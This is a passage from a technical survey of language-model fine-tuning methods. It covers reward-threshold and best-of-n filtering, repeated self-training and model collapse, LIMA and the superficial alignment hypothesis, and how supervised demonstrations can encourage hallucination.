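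RL-Zero, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless, because its training also changed the model less. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the RL-Zero versions answered correctly on 49 to 61 per cent of attempts, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think. In comparisons judged by another language model, RL-Zero's stories beat the base model's about half the time, while Think's and Instruct's did so more than 97 per cent of the time. RL-Zero's reward also came from tasks such as mathematics and code, not mainly from human preferences, so we can infer little from it about PPO on labellers' comparisons.

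Some of the drop in diversity is harmless, because a model that stops making mistakes also stops giving a variety of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect by measuring diversity among correct answers only. They found that correct answers becoming less varied accounted for 38 per cent of the drop on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

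Their results also support the objection that counting likely words is a poor test for mode collapse. After training, Think wrote stories with more varied wording (its score rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but less varied meaning (its score fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

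## 2023 and 2024: selection by reward model, and the cost of a stricter threshold

To build a FeedME training set, OpenAI needed people to rate every sample, including those it would discard. In 2023, several research groups published methods in which a reward model scores the samples instead. Developers can then draw dozens of answers to each prompt and discard nearly all of them, so they have to decide how high a score to require. A stricter threshold raises the average score of the training answers, but it also leaves fewer of them, makes them more alike and increases the influence of the reward model's errors.

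### What a threshold does to a policy

Suppose a model with the policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes answers to a prompt, and a developer keeps those whose score $r(x,y)$ is at least $\tau$. The acceptance rate, $a$, is the probability that an answer passes. The kept answers follow the distribution

$$\pi_\tau(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)/a & \text{if } r(x,y) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

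SFT on these answers trains the new model to match $\pi_\tau$. Dividing by $a$ makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. If the old model wrote one passing answer three times as often as another, the new model should too, even if the rarer answer scored far higher.

Every passing answer becomes $1/a$ times as likely, so the KL divergence from the old policy is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\tau \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \log \frac{1}{a}$$

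This distance from the old policy is 0.69 if half the answers pass, 2.30 if a tenth pass and 4.61 if one in 100 passes. No other policy whose answers all pass is closer to the old one by this measure. In practice the model only approximates the target, because it learns from a limited number of samples and has to generalise to new prompts.

Best-of-*n* selection, which WebGPT used without further training, can also supply answers for SFT. It sets a relative standard. To see how far it moves the policy, let $u$ be the share of the old model's answers that a given answer beats. For a random answer, every value of $u$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely. For the best of $n$ answers, $u$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ could be the best and the other $n-1$ must all rank below it. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this density:

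$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log\left(nu^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that this formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound on the divergence. The formula assumes that the model never writes the same answer twice. If a prompt has two possible answers, one good and one bad, and the model is equally likely to write either, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69, however many answers the developer draws. For 16 answers, the formula gives 1.84. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, which rarely repeat word for word, but can be far off for one-word classifications.

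The table compares best-of-16 selection with a threshold that one in 16 answers passes. Both methods need an average of 16 draws for each answer they keep.

| | Threshold passing 1 in 16 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence from the old policy | 2.77 | at most 1.84 |
| Kept answer is in the top sixteenth | 100% | 64% |
| Kept answer outscores a random one | 97% | 94% |

The last figure for best-of-16 comes from a general limit of $n/(n+1)$ that Beirami and colleagues derive. A threshold with the same divergence of 1.84 would pass 16 per cent of answers, and a kept answer would outscore a random one 92 per cent of the time. Best-of-*n* therefore improves answers slightly more for the same divergence from the old policy.

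These percentages measure success by the judge's own scores. On that measure, the best of 64 answers can beat a single answer at most 98 per cent of the time, but WebGPT's labellers preferred it only 68 per cent of the time. Some of this gap comes from errors in the reward model, and some from disagreements among labellers.

Threshold filtering and best-of-16 sampling differ most on hard prompts. If only 2 per cent of a model's answers to a prompt pass the threshold, 16 draws will contain no passing answer 72 per cent of the time, and filtering will drop the prompt from the training set. Best-of-16 always keeps an answer, so in those cases it trains the model on one that falls below the threshold. A developer can combine the methods by taking the best answer and discarding it if it falls below a minimum score.

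### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

A threshold also changes which prompts the model learns from. Suppose a developer draws 100 answers to each of two prompts, and about 50 answers to the easy prompt pass the threshold but only about 2 to the hard one. About 96 per cent of the training set will then come from the easy prompt. Because the SFT loss averages over examples, the hard prompt will have very little influence on training.

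Raising the threshold can increase the easy prompt's share of the data. If a stricter rule reduced the acceptance rates to 25 per cent for the easy prompt and 0.1 per cent for the hard one, the easy prompt would supply 99.6 per cent of the data. Best-of-*n* avoids this imbalance because it keeps one answer to each prompt.

A developer who wants an absolute threshold can limit the number of answers kept per prompt, or draw more answers to hard prompts. Under the original threshold, the hard prompt would need 25 times as many draws to contribute equally. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) lists the computation wasted on rejected answers among the main drawbacks of training only on successes.

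### When the judge makes mistakes

The calculations so far take the judge's scores as correct. Suppose instead that 10 per cent of a model's samples are excellent, and that a labeller gives a 7 to 60 per cent of the excellent samples and 5 per cent of the others. For every 1,000 samples, requiring one 7 or two independent 7s has these results:

| | One 7 | Two 7s |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent samples kept | 60 | 36 |
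| Other samples kept | 45 | about 2 |
| Share of kept samples that are excellent | 57% | 94% |
| Share of all samples kept | 10.5% | 3.8% |
| Ratings needed | 1,000 | 1,105 |

With a single rating, more than two-fifths of the "perfect" answers are not excellent, mainly because ordinary samples outnumber excellent ones nine to one. A second rating removes almost all of these mistakes. It adds little work because the developer only needs it for samples that already have one 7. Its larger drawback is the loss of 24 of the 60 excellent samples.

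The benefit depends on the labellers making different mistakes, because the stricter rule removes random errors but concentrates shared ones. Suppose 20 per cent of samples are in a confident, padded style that is no better than the others, but each labeller gives 30 per cent of them a 7, compared with 15 per cent of the rest. Requiring one 7 raises that style's share from 20 to 33 per cent. Requiring a 7 from two labellers raises it to 50 per cent, because both have the same taste.

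Scoring an answer twice with a reward model doesn't help, because the model gives it the same score each time. Repeated scoring therefore can't average out the model's errors, just as adding raters can't average out a taste they all share, and a higher threshold selects for those errors more strongly. Stiennon and colleagues saw this effect when they optimized policies too strongly against an early reward model and the summaries got worse.

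For questions with a definite answer, developers can also filter without a reward model by keeping the answer that most samples agree on. If that answer is wrong, however, the filter keeps only wrong answers. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of training methods that use feedback in words, describes filter quality as a critical bottleneck and warns that a model's biases may grow when the same model writes and judges the samples.

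### Why filtering resembles reinforcement learning

Filtered SFT raises a quantity that reinforcement learning maximises, even though it uses no reinforcement learning algorithm. Qin and Springenberg (2025) explain the connection in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, which builds on older work on robot control.

Let $R(y)$ be 1 if an answer passes the filter and 0 if it fails. The expected reward of a new policy $\pi_\theta$ is then the probability that its answer passes. The samples came from the old policy, so the calculation reweights them by how much more or less likely the new policy is to write each one:

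$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\, R(y)\right]$$

For any positive number $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$, and the two sides are equal only when $u = 1$. Putting the ratio of the two policies in place of $u$ gives

$$J(\theta) \ge a\left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[\log \pi_\theta(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}[\log \pi_{\text{old}}(y)]\right)$$

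where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{kept}}$ is the average over samples that passed. The factor $a$ appears because failed samples contribute nothing. Only one term on the right depends on the new policy, and it is the negative of the SFT loss on the kept samples. Reducing that loss therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the same proof and point out that the bound is exact only while the two policies agree. At the start of training, the ratio is 1 for every answer, and both sides equal the acceptance rate. The bound becomes looser as the model moves away. If the new model matches $\pi_\tau$ perfectly, all its answers pass and its expected reward is 100 per cent, but the bound is only $a(1 + \log(1/a))$:

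| Acceptance rate | Lower bound after perfect training | Actual pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 100% |
| 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 1% | 6% | 100% |

A stricter filter thus has a looser bound. This is harmless in the ideal case, because the policy that maximises the bound also has the highest possible reward. But if the same answer can sometimes pass and sometimes fail, maximising the bound and maximising the reward can lead to different policies.

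Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers. The left one gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. A policy that picks levers at random produces twice as many successes with the right lever as with the left. SFT on those successes teaches the new policy to pull the right lever two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. Always pulling the right lever would earn 1, but a policy that never pulled left would have an infinite SFT loss, because a third of the successful examples are left pulls.

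An ordinary answer that occasionally gets a 7 is like the left lever. In the earlier example with one rating per sample, a model that imitated the kept samples exactly would write excellent answers 57 per cent of the time and earn a 7 about 36 per cent of the time. Writing only excellent answers would raise the second figure to 60 per cent.

Qin and Springenberg address this problem by giving each kept sample a weight that increases as the model becomes more likely to write it. In the lever example, right pulls get more and more weight until the policy always pulls right. The weights can grow out of control or make training ignore most of the data, so the researchers limit them.

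They tested the method by training a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully selected worked solutions to reasoning problems. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, was 66.7 per cent, compared with 56.7 per cent for ordinary SFT. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it was 64.1 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent. The AIME gain is only three more problems out of 30, so it is weak evidence.

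Zhu and colleagues tried the same weighting on a 7-billion-parameter model with 10,000 medical exam questions. Ordinary SFT averaged about 33.4 per cent on three tests, while the paper reports two different averages for the weighted version, 33.0 and 36.3. On programming, the weighted version did slightly worse than ordinary SFT. It also took about 16 times as long to train. The mathematics explains a weakness of filtered SFT, but weighting the samples doesn't yet seem to fix it reliably.

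### What the rejected samples could have taught

In the lever example, SFT loses information because it never uses the failures. Every failure came from the left lever, so a method that used the failures would quickly learn to avoid that lever.

Le Roux and colleagues explain why training is unstable when it uses failures in the obvious way, by reversing the SFT loss on them to lower their probability. Lowering an answer's probability from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent improves the reversed loss as much as lowering it from 100 per cent to 1 per cent, and this improvement has no limit. Training can therefore keep pushing down answers that the model has already stopped writing, which damages the rest of its behaviour.

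The TOPR method uses the ordinary SFT update for successful answers. For failed answers, it uses an update that lowers their probability, and this update weakens as the model becomes less likely to write them. If the model is now a tenth as likely to write a failed answer as the model that produced it was, the update is a tenth as strong.

They tested this by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the GSM8K mathematics problems. With the simple reversed loss, accuracy fell substantially during training. PPO stopped improving, and DPO did better but remained well below TOPR. Over several rounds, and with careful selection of the training data, they got 8-billion-parameter models to perform as well as a 70-billion-parameter one.

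A failed answer to a mathematics problem is wrong, but an answer rated below 7 isn't necessarily bad. In the example with one rating, 40 of the 895 rejected samples were excellent. Training against all 895 would discourage some of the model's best answers, so ignoring rejected samples is more defensible when a person rates answers from 1 to 7 than when the answers are to mathematics problems.

Another option is to repair the rejected samples. *Re-ReST* (2024) trains language agents, which act in an environment such as a program that can check their work. The agent attempts each task three times, and attempts that score above a threshold go into the training set. A second model uses the environment's feedback to revise the rest, and the revisions that pass are added too. This could add answers to hard prompts that an ordinary threshold would lose, but it needs feedback detailed enough to guide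 a revision.

### Tests of how strict to be

Some of the clearest experiments on filter strictness use simulated robots and video games, where the program scores every attempt exactly. *Decision Transformer* (2021) introduced *percentile behaviour cloning*, which ranks the recorded experience by the total score of the attempt it came from and imitates only the top 10, 25 or 40 per cent.

The researchers used two kinds of data for the robots. One came from a single policy of medium skill, and the other, the mixed data, came from everything a learning program had done while reaching that level. They also tested Atari games, using 1 per cent of a large set of recorded play. In the table, the robot scores are averages over four tasks. A score of 100 represents an expert policy for the robots and a professional player for the games.

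| Data | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, medium policy | 59.7 | 59.5 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
| Robots, mixed data | 53.7 | 45.9 | 37.5 | 18.6 |
| Breakout (Atari) | 28.5 | 73.5 | 108.2 | 138.9 |
| Pong (Atari) | 2.5 | 13.3 | 72.7 | 85.2 |

Strict filtering nearly tripled the score on the mixed robot data, but made almost no difference when one policy had produced all the data. On Atari it lowered scores sharply, probably because the top 10 per cent contained only about 50,000 steps of play. The game scores varied a lot between training runs, but training on all the data did best in all four games tested.

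Filtering can produce a successful policy even from random behaviour. In another task, a program had to pick up a key in one room and use it to open a door two rooms later. Random actions succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. A policy trained to imitate all of 10,000 random attempts succeeded 1.6 per cent of the time, while one trained on only the successful attempts succeeded 95.1 per cent of the time. When the successful attempts were selected from 1,000 instead of 10,000, the success rate was 69.9 per cent.

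The best percentile therefore depends on how much quality varies and how many samples remain. *Decision Transformer* calls percentile cloning unrealistic in practice because finding the best percentile requires training a policy at each one and running it. Developers who use a rating threshold have the same problem, and testing each model may require new human ratings.

Instead of choosing a single cutoff, Qin and Springenberg set several thresholds and counted each sample once for every threshold it passed. With rated samples, a 5 might count once, a 6 twice and a 7 three times. On mixed data from three simulated robots, this method scored higher than weighting the top 10 per cent equally. For a walking robot, for example, the score rose from 58.8 to 66.2. The method made no consistent difference on data from expert policies, where nearly every sample was good.

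They also tested strict filtering after broader training, in a simulated kitchen where a robot has to handle several objects in order. A policy trained only on the top 5 per cent of one dataset scored 28.9. Training first on a larger dataset that included some failures, then on the top 5 per cent, raised the score to 45.6. Giving better samples more weight raised it to 58.2, close to the 62.5 from training on every example in the strict dataset. The small, highly selected set was much more useful to a policy that already had some general competence. A language model starts with far more general competence than this robot, which may help explain why small sets of selected answers can work well for SFT.

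### Reward models as filters

The language-model methods of 2023 applied similar selection with learned scores. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023) used machine translation, which already had several automatic scoring methods. The model first generates a pool of translations. Developers then fine-tune it on those that score above a threshold, raise the threshold, and fine-tune again on the same pool. If 40 per cent of translations pass the first threshold and 10 per cent pass the second, the target's divergence from the original policy increases from 0.92 to 2.30. The model trains on the highest-scoring translations in both rounds.

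ReST has the same advantage as the kitchen experiment, since the model learns from many acceptable examples before concentrating on a few excellent ones. It also gets more use from each sample, which matters because generating text takes a lot of compute. ReST's translations received significantly higher scores from the reward model than those of a model trained with ordinary supervised learning, and human raters also preferred them. The human preference is more informative because the reward model had chosen the training data.

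Raising the threshold only makes a difference when the reward is graded. *Beyond Human Data* (2023) adapted ReST to problems where an answer is either right or wrong, so the reward is 0 or 1, and thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 keep the same answers. Once a model gets a problem right every time, more filtered samples of that problem can't improve its accuracy, so further progress has to come from problems it still sometimes fails. DeepSeek later used filtered samples of this general kind in training DeepSeek-R1.

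Other methods alternated between selection and training more quickly. RAFT, short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, uses a reward model to rank each new batch of a model's answers and fine-tunes on the best ones. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) drew 16 answers at a time from a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, took one training step on the highest-scoring answer, and repeated the process with the updated model.

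SuperHF also penalises the KL divergence from the original model's distribution to the new one. The SFT loss uses the same direction, so the penalty discourages the new model from dropping answers that the original would write. Mukobi and colleagues treated similarity among the model's outputs as a sign that it was exploiting the reward model. A stronger penalty greatly reduced this similarity but lowered the reward somewhat.

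The researchers compared SuperHF with PPO over 100 training runs with various settings. The reward increased in 85.4 per cent of SuperHF runs and only 15.0 per cent of PPO runs, and 37 per cent of the PPO runs became unstable. PPO is difficult to tune, so these percentages partly reflect which settings the researchers tried. They are still evidence that filtering is easier to get working, which is a practical reason to use it. SuperHF also reached a higher reward than PPO when training started from a model that had already had SFT on instructions. When training started from plain LLaMA, PPO did not improve the reward at all.

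Meta combined demonstrations and selection on a larger scale in Llama 2, released in 2023. It stopped collecting demonstrations for SFT at 27,540, about twice as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and relied on human comparisons for further improvement. Meta trained reward models on those comparisons, used them to pick the best of several answers to each prompt, and fine-tuned on those answers, a method it called rejection sampling. Beirami and colleagues describe the best-of-*n* policy as a teacher. Llama 2 is good evidence that a major developer found the method useful, but it can't show how much selection contributed, because the model's quality also depended on the comparisons and on later training with PPO.

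### Repeated training on a model's own samples

Most of these methods run for several rounds, and the effects of a filter accumulate. Let $s(y)$ be the probability that the judge accepts an answer. If each new model imitates the accepted samples exactly, then after $k$ rounds

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, s(y)^k = \pi_0(y)\, e^{k \log s(y)}$$

This has the same form as the optimal policy for RLHF, with $\log s(y)$ as the reward and a KL penalty of strength $1/k$. Each extra round is like weakening the penalty, which is why ten rounds of FeedME matched RLHF with a $\beta$ of 0.1 in the earlier example with answers A and B.

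The same process strengthens the judge's biases. The confident, padded style that made up 20 per cent of the samples in the earlier example would make up 33 per cent after one round and 80 per cent after four. Adding human demonstrations to every training set limits the effect. If demonstrations made up half of each set, and 20 per cent of the demonstrations had that style, the style's share would level off at about 37 per cent.

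Variety can also disappear by chance. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's documents have an unusual structure. If a developer picks 40 of its documents at random to train the next model, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of them will have that structure. The next model is then less likely to use it, and its training data contains no examples that would restore it. Researchers call this progressive loss of rare patterns *model collapse*.

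In *No Model Required*, Mitchell (2026) tested how the choice of filter affects a model trained repeatedly on its own output. He fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for six generations. Each generation wrote 80 documents, and 40 of them were used to train the next. One series of models used a random selection. Another used the documents in which the model had been least certain of its next token as it wrote. The third used a measure of repetition calculated from the text alone, based on how much of each upcoming passage had already appeared in the document.

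| Change after six generations, compared with random selection | Model's uncertainty | Repetition in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Different three-word sequences | +7% | +42% |
| Vocabulary | +4% | +30% |
| Repeated phrases | −3% | −19% |

None of the differences in the first column was statistically significant, while all those in the second were. All three methods accepted 50 per cent of samples, so the result depended on what the filter selected for, not how strict it was. However, the most successful filter selected directly for low repetition, which is close to what the tests measured, and varied text can still be wrong or unhelpful. The experiment was also small and used no human text after the start.

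Mitchell also summarises earlier research on the problem. Guo and colleagues found that selecting for linguistically acceptable text can make collapse worse, perhaps because such a filter favours typical sentences. Yi and colleagues proved that repeated training with an imperfect judge converges on the judge's biased view of what is correct. Other researchers found that keeping real data in every round, or accumulating all earlier data, prevents errors from growing without limit.

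Meta at first trained each version of Llama 2 only on selected samples from the version before, and one version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta then began to include the best samples from all earlier versions. The human demonstrations in FeedME's training data may have protected against similar losses.

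## 2023 and 2024: what demonstrations teach and what they cannot

Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), by another group mostly at Meta, argued that 1,000 could be enough. It proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis* that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. OpenAI had already suggested something similar when it wrote that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" what GPT-3 could do.

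### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on exactly 1,000 demonstrations, using the ordinary SFT loss and no reinforcement learning.

| Source of the demonstrations | Number | Average answer, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums | 400 | 527 |
| wikiHow, a site of how-to articles | 200 | 1,811 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |
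| A Reddit forum for short stories | 150 | 274 |
| Natural Instructions, a public dataset | 50 | 92 |

LIMA aimed for varied prompts and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. It used highly rated Stack Exchange questions whose best answer scored at least 10, and excluded answers that were very short or very long, used the first person, or referred to other answers. The researchers also wrote answers themselves, often acknowledging the question before answering it.

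LIMA's answers totaled about 685,000 tokens, more than the roughly 550,000 in InstructGPT's 12,725 demonstrations. LIMA therefore shows that a model can learn from few examples, but it doesn't show that a model needs less text.

Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer better or equally good in 65 per cent of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58 per cent with Google's Bard, 46 per cent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 per cent with GPT-4. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of answers by an OpenAI model. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers and rated half of them as excellent and six as failures.

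These results are impressive, but the test suited LIMA. The researchers wrote 230 of the 300 prompts, and they acknowledge that the prompt writers had been in close contact with the people who wrote training examples. A forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, also objects that the paper has no benchmark tests.

Zhou and colleagues tested what made the data effective by training 7-billion-parameter models on different sets of examples and having ChatGPT grade the models' answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. With 2,000 examples, filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. The filtered Stack Exchange data also beat equally well-written wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. But using up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples made no clear difference.

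A few examples of the right kind could still matter a lot. LIMA's original training data had no conversations, and adding 30 raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45 to 76 per cent.

Careful selection may not have been necessary. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, in *Long Is More for Alignment*, picked the 1,000 longest answers from standard datasets, and language models acting as judges preferred the resulting models to ones trained on LIMA's data. Long answers may contain more to learn from, or the judges may just be biased toward length.

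### Getting the same style from a prompt

If SFT mostly selects a style, a good prompt might do the same. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much training had changed the model. They had the chat version of Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

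The base model ranked the same token first 77.7 per cent of the time, and in its top three 92.2 per cent of the time. The tokens it ranked lower were often words of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot", and were more common near the start of an answer. Two models trained with SFT alone showed similar patterns.

This supports the hypothesis, but the percentages understate the change. The base model was continuing an answer that the chat model had begun, so the approach was already set. In an answer of 200 tokens, 8 per cent is 16 tokens, and a single word such as "cannot" can determine whether the user gets any help.

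Lin and colleagues then wrote a fixed prompt, called URIAL, with general instructions and three example answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

| Base model | Simple prompt | URIAL prompt | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
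| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

The prompt matched or beat training for the two stronger base models. However, the example answers imitated the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, with an opening remark, a numbered list and a summary. Those two models also did the grading. Lin and colleagues also found the prompted models weak at code and mathematics, and they don't recommend replacing SFT everywhere.

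### Copying a stronger model's answers

In early 2023 many developers were fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that their models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. At first the models seemed surprisingly good to them, and crowd workers rated about 70 per cent of the best model's answers as at least equal to ChatGPT's.

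The models had learned ChatGPT's style. On questions that ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used a list 13 per cent of the time and the most heavily trained model 81 per cent, about as often as ChatGPT itself when asked again. But when the researchers asked their model to compare two reinforcement learning algorithms, it wrote a confident, well-organised answer in which every claim about the differences was wrong. A crowd worker without specialist knowledge could easily miss these errors.

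They measured accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that Wikipedia can answer:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Training on general conversations made both models worse, while training on a much smaller set of relevant examples closed most of the gap between the larger model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues think the conversational style conflicted with the test. This is plausible, because the test accepts only an exact match, so a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. They concluded that a better base model would help more than further imitation.

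### Skills that keep improving with more examples

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how misleading a preference for style can be. They fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked answers to GSM8K mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7 per cent of new GSM8K problems, and the GSM8K model solved 46.5 per cent. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's instructions for judges, preferred the LIMA model's answers 84 per cent of the time and the GSM8K model's less than 1 per cent.

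They also varied the number of examples. About 100 were enough to fix most formatting errors, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the number rose to the full 7,500. Accuracy $P$ followed a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, doubling the data would multiply accuracy by about 1.15. The law can hold only over a limited range, since accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent.

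This doesn't settle whether SFT taught the model new reasoning or made it use what it already had more reliably. Both would reduce errors. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to replace this dispute with a measurement. They define the complexity of a task $T$ for a model with parameters $\theta$ as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a score of $\delta$:

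$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The program can contain a prompt, a small change to the parameters, or compressed examples for fine-tuning, so evidence from LIMA and URIAL can be compared on the same scale. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but the length of any program that works is an upper limit on it.

In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction following, programs as short as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some tasks. Getting the best performance from a base model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, but after post-training a far shorter program reached the same level. Both sides of the dispute were partly right, because a little information is enough to make a base model good at many tasks, but further improvement can take much more.

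Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They isolated the part of training that only adjusts the final choice of tokens and found that this part accounted for much of the effect, especially on safety and toxic language, but not all of it.

### How a correct demonstration can encourage guessing

Even if SFT adds little knowledge, the facts in a demonstration can affect how the model uses the knowledge it has. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained why in a 2023 talk about hallucinations, which are plausible false statements by language models. According to the news site The Decoder, one of his examples paired the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model already knows this, training on the example reinforces the habit of giving answers it knows.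 Another example asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. The answer, "Solo", is correct, but if the model has never learned it, the example teaches the model to name a film without knowing which one is right.

Conversely, a labeller who writes "I don't know" in answer to a question the model could answer trains it to withhold knowledge. The Decoder describes this half of Schulman's argument as being about training on incorrect answers, which has a similar effect because what the model learns to write no longer depends on what it knows.

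Leo Gao had made the argument in both directions in a 2021 forum post, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Let $h$ be a fact that the labeller knew and the model doesn't. The model's best imitation of the labeller is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, h)$$

A model that draws its answer from this distribution guesses a fact and then writes as confidently as someone who knew it. For example, a labeller who knows when an actor was born always states the year. A model imitating the labeller also states a year every time, because saying "I don't know" would be a worse imitation. If it gives the right year a probability of 30 per cent, it will be wrong 70 per cent of the time.

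A labeller can't avoid this just by being accurate, because the right demonstration depends on the model's knowledge, which the labeller can't see. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers, since the small model lacks much of ChatGPT's knowledge. Goldberg discussed the same concern in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), as did Gudibande and colleagues.

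Schulman's proposed remedy used both stages of training. Demonstrations can show a model how to express doubt or question a premise, and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so, because the reward depends on whether its own answers are right. InstructGPT's TruthfulQA scores fit this to some extent, though automatic grading exaggerated the gain from PPO. Schulman also pointed out that the reward model in RLHF, because it is trained on comparisons, predicts which answer is better but is a poor measure of how much better. Labellers may also miss a single false claim in a long answer.

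### Testing known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested Schulman's argument with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. To estimate what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten prompts, each containing four worked examples. For each prompt they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, which gave 170 answers per question.

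| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right for all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right for some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples are right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers is right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy.

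By 50 epochs the model had learned every training answer, but the longer training had lowered its accuracy on other questions. Accuracy was about 0.8 percentage points lower for each additional 10 per cent of the training set made up of unknown facts that the model had learned, and about 0.7 points higher for each additional 10 per cent made up of known facts that it had learned. The effect also appeared for types of fact that were not in the training data, but it was less than half as strong.

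The researchers also trained models on a single category at a time:

| Training facts | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Accuracy on highly known facts after 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The model trained on unknown facts was wrong on nearly half the questions that the base model had reliably answered. Training on facts the model sometimes got wrong worked better than training on those it knew best, because it improved recall of other facts the model sometimes got wrong. SFT therefore taught more than style, even though it added few facts.

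These results could mean that the model learned to guess, as Schulman argued, or that memorising unfamiliar answers damaged its stored knowledge. Another experiment favours the first explanation. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts and replaced the answers to the unknown ones with "I don't know". When training stopped at the best point, the model answered 58.7 per cent of the test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 epochs.

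The change reduced right answers from 43 to 36 per cent of all questions and wrong answers from 57 to 22 per cent. This is a good trade for many uses, but the result doesn't fully rule out damage from memorising, because one repeated phrase is much easier to learn than thousands of separate facts.

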